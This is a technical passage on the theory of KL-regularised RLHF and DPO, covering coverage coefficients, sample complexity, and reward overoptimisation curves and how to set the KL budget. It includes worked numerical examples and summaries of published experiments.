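Suppose the developer in the running example draws 100 pairs from the reference model and the judge has κ = 1. Response c, with reference probability 0.01, appears in two pairs on average. It beats response a 50% of the time and response b 27% of the time, so it wins 41% of its comparisons. If it appears in two pairs, it wins both with probability 0.17. If it wins both, the maximum-likelihood reward for c has no upper limit, and the tuned model gives c every time, whatever the value of β.

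The number of appearances varies from dataset to dataset, but the chance of this outcome stays at about one in six:

| what happens to c in 100 pairs | share of datasets | fitted reward for c |
|---|---|---|
| never appears | 14% | undetermined |
| wins every comparison | 17% | no upper limit |
| loses every comparison | 31% | no lower limit |
| wins some and loses some | 38% | finite |

Regularising the fit keeps the score finite but adds no information about c. A run of losses does little harm here because c is a bad response. If c were the best response, the same losses would make the tune discard it, and the developer would never find out.

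With more data, the typical error in a response's score shrinks in proportion to 1/√(M · π_ref(y)), because M · π_ref(y) determines how often judges see the response. After 100 pairs, the standard error of the gap between a and b is about 0.33. The score for c needs about 2,000 pairs to become that precise.

The regret weights each response's squared error by the response's tuned probability, π(y). The squared error is proportional to 1/(M · π_ref(y)), so a response's contribution grows with π(y)/π_ref(y), the factor by which the tune has raised its probability.

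### The coverage coefficient

The average of that factor under the tuned model is the coverage coefficient:

C(π) = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = Σ_y π(y|x)²/π_ref(y|x)

It equals 1 for the reference model and grows as the tuned model favours responses that the reference model rarely gives. It converts test error into error on the tuned model's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π|r̂ − r*| ≤ √( C(π) · E_ref[(r̂ − r*)²] )

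At β = 0.5, the model tuned on the true reward has a coefficient of 1.8. The model tuned on the wrong rewards of 0, 1 and 4 has a coefficient of about 80, although it is only 3.8 nats from the reference model. The wrong reward's mean squared error is 0.16 on the reference model's responses, but the inequality bounds its average error on the tuned model's responses only at 3.58. The actual average error equals this bound because all of the error is on c.

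*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* uses the square root of such a coefficient and splits it into one factor for prompts and another for responses. The prompt factor matters when a developer reuses old comparisons. If judges compared answers about travel and the tune is for medical questions, coverage is poor even before the model changes.

A KL budget does not guarantee good coverage. The logarithm of C(π) is always at least the KL divergence, but it can be far larger. For example, raising a response's probability from e^(−20), about two in a billion, under the reference model to 10% under the tuned model adds only 1.7 nats of KL divergence but raises C(π) to nearly 5 million. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) points out that a model within K nats of the reference can make a response up to about exp(K/π(y|x)) times as likely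 as it was. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) therefore treats coverage as a separate assumption that the KL constraint does not imply.

For whole texts, the coefficient is nearly always enormous. In Song and colleagues' summarisation experiments, even the tuned model closest to the reference model was 27 nats away from it. Its coverage coefficient must therefore be at least e^27, or more than 500 billion, and a guarantee proportional to it is useless. Such tuning can still work because a reward model doesn't learn each text's score separately.

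Zhao and colleagues define a second measure, data coverage, that takes this into account. Data coverage D² is the smallest number for which the squared difference between any two reward functions the reward model could represent, on any single response, is at most D² times their mean squared difference on the reference model's responses. For comparisons, the definition first allows for the constant that comparisons cannot determine. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, D² can be as low as order d, however many responses there are, provided the reference model's responses vary in all d features.

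Song and colleagues give an example with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The third response's score is always twice the second's minus the first's, so comparing the first two determines it. Suppose the second scores 1 higher than the first, all three start with probability ⅓, and β = 1. The tuned probabilities are then 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both compared responses, including the winner, have become less likely, while the probability of the response nobody judged has doubled. This is one reason DPO can make winning responses less probable. The outcome is right if the features capture what judges value, but otherwise it is a serious error.

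### Coverage of every candidate or only of the best model

Theorists use three coverage conditions, which differ in the models that the comparisons have to cover. Global coverage limits π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for every possible model. In the running example the limit is 100, reached by a model that always gives c. Local coverage limits the ratio only for models within some KL budget. Target-only coverage limits it only for π*, for which the limit is 2.1 at β = 0.5. A guarantee that needs only this last condition is the most useful, because it holds even if the data contain little information about responses that a good model would avoid.

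To see why an ordinary tune has trouble earning such a guarantee, split its regret into two parts. Because π̂ is the best model for the learned reward,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π*[r* − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r*]

The first term, which target-only coverage can control, measures how much the learned reward underrates the best model's responses. The second measures how much it overrates the tuned model's responses. The tune selects those responses for their high learned rewards, so they can fall wherever the learned reward's errors are large. In the running example with the wrong reward at β = 0.5, the first term is −0.01 and the second is 3.58.

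One remedy is pessimism, which lowers the scores of uncertain responses until they are unlikely to be overrated, so the second term is no longer a problem. Song and colleagues credit Zhan and colleagues with proving that target-only coverage is then enough, but note that the method requires too much computation for language models. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) also uses pessimism, and proves that this kind of coverage is necessary and sufficient for the fast learning rate described below when the objective is KL-regularised.

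Song and colleagues prove a guarantee for tuning without pessimism when the data have local coverage. If the learned reward stays between −R and R, the tuned model stays within 2R/β nats of the reference model, so the data only have to cover models within that distance. They conjecture that covering only the target model is not enough with a plain KL penalty, because a small divergence still allows exponentially large probability ratios.

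Wu and colleagues later proved a guarantee for the plain method, which they call greedy sampling: fit the reward by maximum likelihood and tune on it without any adjustment. Its apparent advantage over this result is that it has no separate coverage coefficient when the pairs come from the reference model. But the number of comparisons it requires includes a factor of (6/β) · e^(2/β + 1), which is about 120 at β = 1, 1,800 at β = 0.5 and 79 billion at β = 0.1. The factor arises because a tune can multiply any response's probability by at most e^(1/β). Instead of making an assumption about coverage, the theorem uses the worst coverage that β permits, so the required number of comparisons is reasonable when β is large but too high to be useful when β is small.

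DPO needs the strongest condition, global coverage. Song and colleagues show this with a reference model that gives only two of three possible responses. Suppose DPO learns the implicit rewards of those two almost perfectly but sets both 0.1 too low at β = 1. Their probabilities then add up to about 0.90, and the remaining 0.10 goes to the third response, which the reference model never gives, so the KL divergence is infinite. An ordinary tune avoids this because it measures the divergence on the model's own samples.

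Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) keeps the DPO loss on the old comparisons and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples from the model. These samples have no labels, so they require only extra computation but provide no new information about the reward. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO reduced the divergence from 69 to 49 nats and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44% to 51%. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the divergence fell from 45 to 27 nats and the win rate rose from 42% to 46%.

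If the pairs come from a model other than the reference, the data have to cover more. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) analyses this case for tasks with several steps, and requires the data to include every action the reference model might take in the situations the best model reaches. This is because π* keeps some probability on everything the reference model does. A dataset of polished answers from a stronger model can fail to meet this requirement because it leaves out the ordinary mistakes the reference model makes.

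### How many comparisons a tune needs

Let ε be the regret that the developer will accept. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for small ε and β below ¼, there are problems on which every method needs at least about

min( 1/(βε), 1/ε² ) · log N

comparisons, where N is roughly the number of reward functions that differ noticeably from one another. Their own method matches the 1/(βε) rate when ε is small enough. Without KL regularisation, the usual rate is 1/ε². Halving ε then requires four times as many comparisons, instead of twice as many.

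The faster rate arises because the regret depends on the squared error of the learned reward, which shrinks like 1/M. Without the penalty, the loss depends on the error itself, which shrinks only like 1/√M. The faster rate gives fewer comparisons only when ε is below β. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, it gives 1,000 comparisons, while the slower rate gives 10,000.

However, the constants can be large. For pairwise judgements, Zhao and colleagues' upper bound includes a factor of e^B, where B is the range of the reward.

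The fast rate also applies only to the objective. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves bounds of order 1/M for the objective but only 1/√M for the gap in mean true reward. In the running example, if the learned reward for b is 0.9 instead of 1 at β = 1, the objective falls by 0.0012 and the mean true reward by 0.023. The objective falls less because, near the best model, a smaller KL penalty almost exactly offsets a small loss of reward.

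How the rate depends on coverage was unclear until 2026. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, nearly settled the question for a simple case in which the learner sees noisy rewards instead of comparisons and shares nothing between responses. With S prompts, A possible responses to each and a largest ratio C* between π* and the reference model, the regret is of order

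S·A·C*/(βM) when β is large, and √(S·A·C*/M) when β is small

The paper also proves matching lower bounds, up to logarithmic factors. Its method subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each score, so the result doesn't show that a plain tune does as well. No language model could learn this way, because the number of possible texts makes the factor S·A astronomically large. In practice, shared features have to reduce that factor.

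### Judging responses from the tuned model

A single batch of pairs from the reference model spends most of the judges' time on responses that the reference model prefers. Zhao and colleagues collect two batches instead:

1. Draw about D²/β² pairs from the reference model, fit a reward and tune on it. This is enough to bring the reward error below about β on every response.
2. Draw about 1/(βε) pairs from the resulting model, refit the reward on both batches together, and tune again from the original reference model.

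Once every error is below β, the first tuned model's probability for each response is within a constant factor of the final model's. The second batch therefore covers the final model well, and the coverage coefficient affects only the size of the first batch. For example, if coverage is 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, each batch needs 10,000 comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms, whereas a guarantee in which coverage multiplies the whole sample size would require a million.

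The second batch also tends to correct the errors that do the most harm. In the running example, the model tuned on the wrong reward at β = 1 gives c 25% of the time. Among 100 new pairs from that model, about 37 compare c with a or b, and c wins only about 13 of them, so the refitted reward for c falls sharply. Getting 37 such comparisons from the reference model would take about 1,900 pairs.

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to many rounds of DPO, each using comparisons between the current model's own responses. If the batches are large enough, each round moves the model closer to the target, which improves the coverage of the next batch. The method needs about C · log(1/ε) comparisons to reduce the error in the model's parameters to ε, where C measures coverage in terms of features. They prove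 that any method restricted to pairs of responses from the starting model needs about C/ε² comparisons in the worst case.

The logarithmic scaling cannot hold for arbitrarily small errors. Each verdict is a noisy yes or no and carries limited information, so any method eventually needs on the order of 1/ε² verdicts to learn a parameter to within ε. Fresh comparisons remove the factor of C, which greatly reduces the number of verdicts needed if coverage is poor but makes little difference if it is good. Kim and colleagues found in their experiments that DPO on fresh comparisons outperformed DPO on old ones and improved steadily from round to round. They also propose a method that needs only two rounds and chooses the pairs before training by a calculation on their features.

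Sampling from the tuned model shows judges the overrated responses but keeps underrated ones from them. Suppose c were the best response in the running example, with a true reward of 2. In about 6% of datasets of 100 pairs, c would still lose every comparison it appeared in. An unregularised fit would then give it an unboundedly low reward, so the tuned model would never produce it for the judges to reconsider.

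Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, address this by adding a bonus for pairs whose features differ from those already compared. They take the features from the language model's last layer and compute the bonus from past comparisons. They report better results than strong baselines. Wu and colleagues use a simpler safeguard, comparing one response from the current model with one from the reference model in every round. In small simulations with six possible responses, this method did almost as well as methods that deliberately explore.

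### Several reference models and moving ones

A developer may have two suitable starting models, such as one that writes well and another that reasons well. One option is to penalise divergence from both, with weights α₁ and α₂ that add up to 1. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* solves this problem exactly. The weighted sum of the divergences equals the divergence from a single blended model, minus a constant:

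π_blend(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^α₁ · π₂(y|x)^α₂

The known-reward formula then applies with π_blend as the reference model. Because the blend multiplies probabilities, a response is likely only if it is reasonably likely under both models, and it has probability zero if either model gives it probability zero.

Reversing the order of the models in the KL divergence gives an ordinary average of their probabilities, which keeps every response that either model gives. Suppose the second model assigns responses a, b and c probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. With equal weights, c gets 0.08 in the multiplied blend and 0.21 in the average. However, the usual formula for the solution doesn't apply to the reversed penalty, and the paper's bound on its regret shrinks only like 1/√M. A developer who wants the wider coverage can instead use the average as a single reference model and keep the ordinary penalty.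 They can sample from the average by picking one of the two models at random for each response.

Some developers replace the reference model during the tune. If the learned reward stays the same, this weakens the penalty. Each time the developer tunes at β and makes the result the new reference, the probabilities are multiplied by another factor of exp(r̂/β) and renormalised, so T rounds at β are equivalent to one round at β/T. In the running example with the wrong reward, the mean true reward is 0.488 after one round at β = 2, 0.481 after two and 0.087 after four. The developer should therefore keep measuring the divergence from the original model, because the divergence from the latest reference only measures the change since that reference was set.

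He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, use a compromise. Their reference is a multiplied blend of the initial model, with weight α, and the current model, with weight 1 − α. If each step reaches its optimum and the learned reward is fixed, the process settles where

log π = α · log π_ref + (1 − α) · log π + r̂/β + constant

Solving for π gives the ordinary formula with αβ in place of β, so the initial model still limits the tune. On a helpfulness task, the model trained with the modified algorithm beat the initial model 88% of the time according to an AI judge, compared with 81% for the standard algorithm. The modified algorithm also reached a higher learned reward at the same divergence. An ordinary tune could in principle reach the same end point, so the improvement probably comes from easier training.

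### A stronger reference or a broader one

A stronger reference model already gives good responses often, so the tune can use a larger β. Suppose further training on example answers raises the reference probability of b from 0.39 to 0.70, with 0.29 for a and still 0.01 for c. The developer wants a mean true reward of 0.825 and chooses β on the assumption that the learned reward is right:

| | original reference | stronger reference |
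|---|---|---|
| β chosen | 0.5 | 1.42 |
| KL divergence if the reward is right (nats) | 0.400 | 0.041 |
| mean true reward if the reward is right | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| mean true reward if c's learned reward is 4 | 0.087 | 0.756 |

The reward model is equally wrong in both cases, but the second tune depends on it much less. Improving the reference model first is therefore one of the safest ways to improve the final result when good example answers are available.

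Training on a narrow set of examples risks making the model less varied. If it almost never gives the best kind of answer, judges won't see that answer and the KL penalty will keep the tune from reaching it. Bad responses also become rarer, but this helps less than it might seem, because the error needed to make a response common grows only like log(1/p) as its reference probability p falls, while the typical error in a separately learned score grows like 1/√p.

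A developer can check whether the reference model produces good answers by drawing many responses to each prompt and asking judges whether any of them is good. If 1% of the model's responses are good, a set of 64 contains at least one good response 47% of the time. Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that picking the best of several reference responses can rival a well-tuned model in open-ended conversation, which suggests that the reference model often produces good answers frequently enough. If even large sets rarely contain a good answer, the developer needs better example answers or a different starting model, because lowering β would mostly amplify errors in the reward.

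The developer can use different models for the penalty and the comparisons. Suppose the penalty in the running example keeps its original reference, but the pairs come from a broader sampler that gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Out of 100 pairs, about 18 now include c, up from two. The standard error of c's score falls from about 1.5 to 0.5, while the standard error of the gap between a and b rises only from 0.33 to 0.35. Raising a language model's sampling temperature has a similar effect because it evens out the token probabilities. But if the sampler differs too much from the reference model, its comparisons can badly distort the learned reward when judges disagree.

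### When to collect new comparisons

New comparisons are most useful after a first, gentle tune. Before any tuning, the developer doesn't know which reward errors tuning will amplify. After an aggressive tune, the model may produce little besides a few overrated responses, and the developer learns little from comparing near-identical responses. Zhao and colleagues' condition for the first stage is that the reward error be no larger than β, which suggests using a larger β for the first tune when the first batch of comparisons is small.

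The coverage coefficient is a poor way to decide when to collect more comparisons because it is very large for whole texts and hard to estimate from samples. A better test is to have judges compare a few hundred pairs from the current model and see how well the learned reward predicts their choices. If its predictions are clearly worse than on pairs from the reference model, after allowing for the new pairs being closer in quality, the tune has moved beyond the data. The developer should then collect a full batch and refit the reward on the old and new comparisons together, since the old ones are still evidence against responses the model no longer gives.

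Comparisons from an AI judge are cheap enough to collect continuously, but Kim and colleagues warn that repeated training on one AI judge's verdicts can lead to overfitting or degenerate output. New pairs improve coverage of the responses but don't correct the judge's biases, so people should label some of them. Once the learned reward predicts choices on the current model's responses as well as it does on the reference model's, changing the source of the pairs helps little further. The remaining error then comes mainly from noise in the verdicts, and reducing it takes more comparisons.

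## Setting the KL budget from the number of comparisons

A reward model fitted to more comparisons stays accurate further from the reference model, so a developer with more data can use a larger KL budget. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward changes as a tune uses up its budget, but they found no simple rule linking that change to the amount of data. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed that the budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

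### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter gold model in place of the true reward, so they could score as many responses as they liked. They fitted reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to 90,000 comparisons and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each one. They used both reinforcement learning, nearly always without a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. They calculated its divergence from the reference model as log n − (n − 1)/n, so 1,000 samples correspond to about 6 nats.

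Under both methods the gold reward rose and then fell. Two curves fitted the results, where d = √KL and R is the gain in gold reward over the reference model:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (u − v · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (u − v · log d)

The positive numbers u and v differ between the two methods and between reward models. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak of each curve, and the other rows below follow from the same formulas:

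| | best-of-n | reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | u/(2v) | e^(u/v − 1) |
| gain at the peak | u²/(4v) | v · e^(u/v − 1) |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the peak's | 7.4 times the peak's |
| share of the peak gain at half the peak's KL | 91% | 95% |
| share of the peak gain at twice the peak's KL | 83% | 92% |

If these curves are right, halving the ideal budget does less harm than doubling it, so a developer who is unsure is better off choosing the smaller budget.

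Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning curve cannot be right near the reference model, because its slope there is infinite. Larger reward models had smaller values of v, which made the peak higher and moved it to a larger KL divergence. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline after the peak to responses unlike those in the comparison data, for which the learned reward no longer tracks the gold one.

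Reinforcement learning needed far more nats of divergence than best-of-n for the same rise in gold reward, and for the same fall. Changes to a model that affect neither reward still add to the divergence, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare methods. When they plotted gold reward against learned reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

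With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693. More passes over the same data barely helped. The loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different comparisons. The threshold may be specific to this set-up, because all the models belonged to the GPT-3 family. It was also about the same for small and large reward models, which contradicted other results inside OpenAI.

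Gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for a 6-billion-parameter language model as for the 1.2-billion-parameter one. The larger model gained less from the tune because it started out better.

### A KL penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues also repeated the reinforcement learning with several KL penalties. A larger penalty made the run settle at a smaller divergence, but the gold reward at any given divergence was the same with or without the penalty. Adding a penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping the run early.

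The known-reward formula gives the highest reward available at each divergence, but only for the reward the tune optimises. As the formula predicts, the penalty raised the learned reward reached at a given divergence. The gold reward did not rise with it, so the penalty only widened the gap between the two rewards.

The result may not hold under other training settings, since Gao and colleagues saw signs that it was sensitive to them. Their training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how far each update moves the model from a recent version of itself, which slows the growth of the divergence even when the KL coefficient is zero. Their experiment therefore compared two forms of restraint, and does not show that a tune can work without restraint.

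A developer can then choose between a penalty and early stopping mostly for convenience. A penalty makes the run settle, so exactly when it stops matters less. Early stopping lets one run pass through many divergences, so searching for the peak takes less compute.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

DPO also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

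For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. The form of the 2022 reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The best-of-n form, a quadratic in √KL, fitted about equally well, so the data do not favour either form.

Tunes with a low β often reached their highest win rate after only a quarter of the data. Over the rest of that single pass, the win rate declined while the divergence kept growing. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once. IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did at the same β, and with the largest model its win rate declined little or not at all.

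Penalising length did not remove the overoptimisation. The training loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward gave no useful warning of it, since neither was clearly related to the win rate among models of the same size. A developer using DPO therefore has to save checkpoints during the first pass and have their responses judged to find the best model.

### A ceiling set by the budget and the data

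None of these curves gives the right KL budget for a particular number of comparisons. To address this, Aouad and colleagues ask how much true reward any method of fitting the reward could gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats.

Their model has a large pool of possible responses. Each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. (σ(z) still denotes the logistic function.) Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, so p measures how much of what developers learn on some prompts carries over to others. The developer fixes M pairs in advance, and judges compare them. A prompt then arrives, and the tuned model picks one of the relevant responses. The reference model's choice does not depend on the rewards, so its mean reward is μ. The gain is the tuned model's expected true reward minus μ.

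The first half of the result limits the gain by the budget. No model's objective can exceed the best possible one, β · log E_ref[exp(r/β)], so for any reward r and any β

E_π[r] ≤ β · KL(π‖π_ref) + β · log E_ref[exp(r/β)]

Let r be the true reward minus μ, and apply the inequality to the joint distribution of the rewards, the data and the chosen response. The tuned and reference models differ only in how they choose the response, so the divergence between the two joint distributions is the tune's average KL divergence, which is at most K. Under the reference model, the chosen response's reward is an ordinary normal draw, and the last term equals σ²/(2β). Therefore

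gain ≤ βK + σ²/(2β)

This holds for every β, and the right-hand side is smallest at β = σ/√(2K), which gives

gain ≤ σ · √(2K)

A developer who knew a normally distributed reward exactly would reach this limit. The optimal model's mean reward would be higher by σ²/β, and its KL divergence from the original model would be σ²/(2β²) nats, so the gain would equal σ√(2KL). This explains why the gold reward in the 2022 experiments at first grew roughly in proportion to √KL.

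The second half limits the gain by the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The verdicts say nothing about any other response, so choosing one of those yields μ on average and no gain. At best, the developer knows the reward of every compared response exactly and picks the best relevant one, or falls back on the average if all of them are worse. Let Z be the resulting gain, which is the larger of zero and the highest value of r_i − μ among the relevant compared responses. For any t > 0, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(r_i − μ)) over those responses. There are at most 2pM of them on average, so

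E[exp(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM · exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2)

Since exp(t · E[Z]) is never more than E[exp(tZ)], taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

The best choice of t makes the right-hand side σ · √(2 · log(1 + 2pM)). Both limits apply at once, so

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The argument never uses the accuracy of the verdicts, so the ceiling is the same for noisy and noiseless judges.

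The table gives the upper limit on what the tune can achieve when the KL budget is too large to be a constraint. In the first case every response is relevant to every prompt, and in the second only one response in 1,000 is relevant to a given prompt.

| comparisons M | log(1 + 2pM) for p = 1 (nats) | ceiling for p = 1 | log(1 + 2pM) for p = 0.001 (nats) | ceiling for p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
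| 600 | 7.1 | 3.77σ | 0.8 | 1.26σ |
| 6,000 | 9.4 | 4.33σ | 2.6 | 2.27σ |
| 60,000 | 11.7 | 4.84σ | 4.8 | 3.10σ |
| 300,000 | 13.3 | 5.16σ | 6.4 | 3.58σ |

With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only 37%, from 3.77σ to 5.16σ. This is because comparing more responses amounts to making more draws from a normal distribution, and the best draw improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

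### How close a developer can come to the ceiling

A ceiling would be of little use if no method came near it. Aouad and colleagues show that one does, by choosing about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair of them once. If the judge is noiseless, the verdicts give the full ranking. For each prompt, the developer then draws about e^K of the relevant responses at random and picks the highest-ranked one, which keeps the divergence within K nats. When K and the amount of data are both large, the gain is close to

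σ · √(2 · min{K, log(p · √(2M))})

Since log √M is half of log M, this is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. If the judge is noisy, the developer can rank the responses by the share of comparisons each one wins. The same law then holds in the limit, but approaching that limit takes more comparisons.

For realistic numbers of comparisons, the gain is somewhat lower than this formula gives. With p = 1, 300,000 comparisons are enough to rank 774 responses, and the best of 774 normal draws is on average 3.2σ above the mean. With 600 comparisons, only 34 responses can be ranked, and the best of 34 draws is on average 2.1σ above the mean.

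In practice, K should grow like log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one allows larger errors and cannot increase the most the tune can achieve. The upper bound implies adding about 2.3 nats to K for every tenfold increase in comparisons, and the construction implies about half that.

The rule determines how fast the budget should grow but not its starting value, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. It also assumes that the tune uses its nats efficiently. Reinforcement learning does not, so its KL may exceed the figures in the table long before its true reward peaks. The theory also predicts that true reward will plateau rather than decline, because a larger budget never lowers the expected true reward when the learned reward is a correct posterior mean. The decline after the peak comes from errors in fitted reward models,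 which the theory leaves out.

### Testing the law on 300,000 comparisons

To test the predicted dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and drew 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Pairing the responses gave 300 comparisons per prompt. They fitted learned rewards of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

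For the evaluation they used 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, enough for best-of-n up to about 8 nats. For each learned reward, they found the n that gave the highest average gold reward and recorded the gain at that peak. They then fitted the peak gains to an intercept plus a multiple of some function of M. For the 0.6-billion-parameter reward model with noiseless labels, the fits explained the following share of the variation:

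| function of M | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. For the smallest reward model, they do not distinguish √log M from log M, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better (0.954 against 0.951). The two functions are almost linearly related over this range of M. With the two larger reward models and noiseless labels, √log M fitted significantly better. The difference hardly matters for planning, because under either law a fixed improvement requires multiplying the number of comparisons.

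The pattern also held when they drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of them. It held again when they replaced best-of-n with the formula for the best tuned model, which they applied by reweighting the 8,192 responses to each prompt. The gold scores were not exactly normal, since low scores were more spread out than high ones on four prompts they examined.

The evidence is limited despite the high R². The fits have a free intercept and slope, so they test the shape of the law but not the level of the ceiling. They also concern the height of the peak, whereas the rule for K concerns its position. The researchers added data by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the results do not show what happens when a developer collects more comparisons on the same prompts. No human judged any response, and no language model went through a full tune.

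### Which β works in practice

Recent experiments disagree widely about the best β. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories using online DPO, in which an AI judge compares fresh pairs of responses throughout training. They tried five values of β from 0.1 to 0.002, and a 32-billion-parameter gold judge rated the stories highest at the smallest value. The peak Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses, rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002. The best β may be lower still, since they tested nothing below 0.002.

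Zhang and colleagues, also using online comparisons, got their best results with β in the middle of their range. After three rounds, the win rate was 92.3% at β = 0.1, 92.8% at 0.03 and 92.1% at 0.01. These differences are about the size of the variation they report between runs, and the same preference model supplied the training labels and judged the wins. Scores on a mathematics test also peaked at 0.03, again by a small margin.

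A much larger β worked best in *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), where a language model judged its own responses and often failed to distinguish good ones from bad ones. With DPO at β = 0.1, the tuned model solved 5.06% of the test problems on the first attempt. The best configuration, with β = 5, solved 13.56%, which was still worse than training on example answers.

The best values of β in these experiments span a factor of 2,500, partly because β has no fixed meaning across tunes. The pattern is also consistent with differences in reward error. Fresh comparisons from a judge trained for the task allowed a low β, while unreliable comparisons required a high one.

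A tune can also score highly with a gold judge despite a loss that the judge does not penalise. In one of Raychev and colleagues' tunes at β = 0.02, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. When they had a different AI evaluator compare the results of two kinds of training judge, the gold judge's preference largely disappeared. The winner took 42 of 80 comparisons, too few to distinguish from chance.

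Their results also qualify the earlier finding that larger language models do not overoptimise sooner. When the training judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, the gold rating peaked at around step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter model and around step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter model. These figures count training steps, not nats, so the larger model may have moved further from its starting point per step. A number of training steps that suits one model can still be far too many for another.

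### Best-of-n as a test of the learned reward

Since published values of β do not transfer, developers have to find the peak for their own reward model. They can do this with best-of-n by increasing n, which requires no training. Best-of-n also works when people judge the answers. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) used it to choose answers from a model that could browse the web, and people preferred those answers to ones written by human demonstrators 56% of the time.

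The table shows what each n corresponds to. The last two columns assume normally distributed rewards and perfect scores.

| n | log n − (n − 1)/n (nats) | average gain | highest possible gain at that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.0σ | 1.1σ |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.8σ | 1.9σ |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.3σ | 2.5σ |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.8σ | 3.0σ |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 3.2σ | 3.4σ |

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula in the second column is an upper bound on the KL divergence, not always its exact value. The bound is close for long texts, because the model rarely produces the same one twice, but it can be loose when the model has only a few likely responses.

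The peak of a best-of-n sweep does not translate directly into a KL budget for a tune. In the running example with learned rewards of 0, 1 and 4, best-of-n gives the good response b with probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.60ⁿ:

| n | mean true reward | probability of c | mean learned reward | KL divergence (nats) | log n − (n − 1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.390 | 0.010 | 0.430 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.620 | 0.020 | 0.700 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
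| 8 | 0.906 | 0.077 | 1.215 | 0.86 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 0.526 | 0.474 | 2.423 | 1.99 | 3.17 |
| 256 | 0.076 | 0.924 | 3.771 | 4.06 | 4.55 |

Best-of-n peaks at n = 8, with a mean true reward of 0.906. A KL-regularised tune on the same learned reward peaks at only 0.508, after 0.26 nats. If the developer ran the tune to 0.86 nats because best-of-n did well there, its mean true reward would be 0.46. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so c's score of 4 has no more effect than a score of 1.01 would. The tune also uses the size of the scores, so the error in c's score does much more damage.

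The mean learned reward carries over better from best-of-n to the tune. It is 1.2 at the best-of-n peak and 1.0 at the tune's peak. This agrees with a 2022 finding that the two methods look more alike when plotted against the learned reward.

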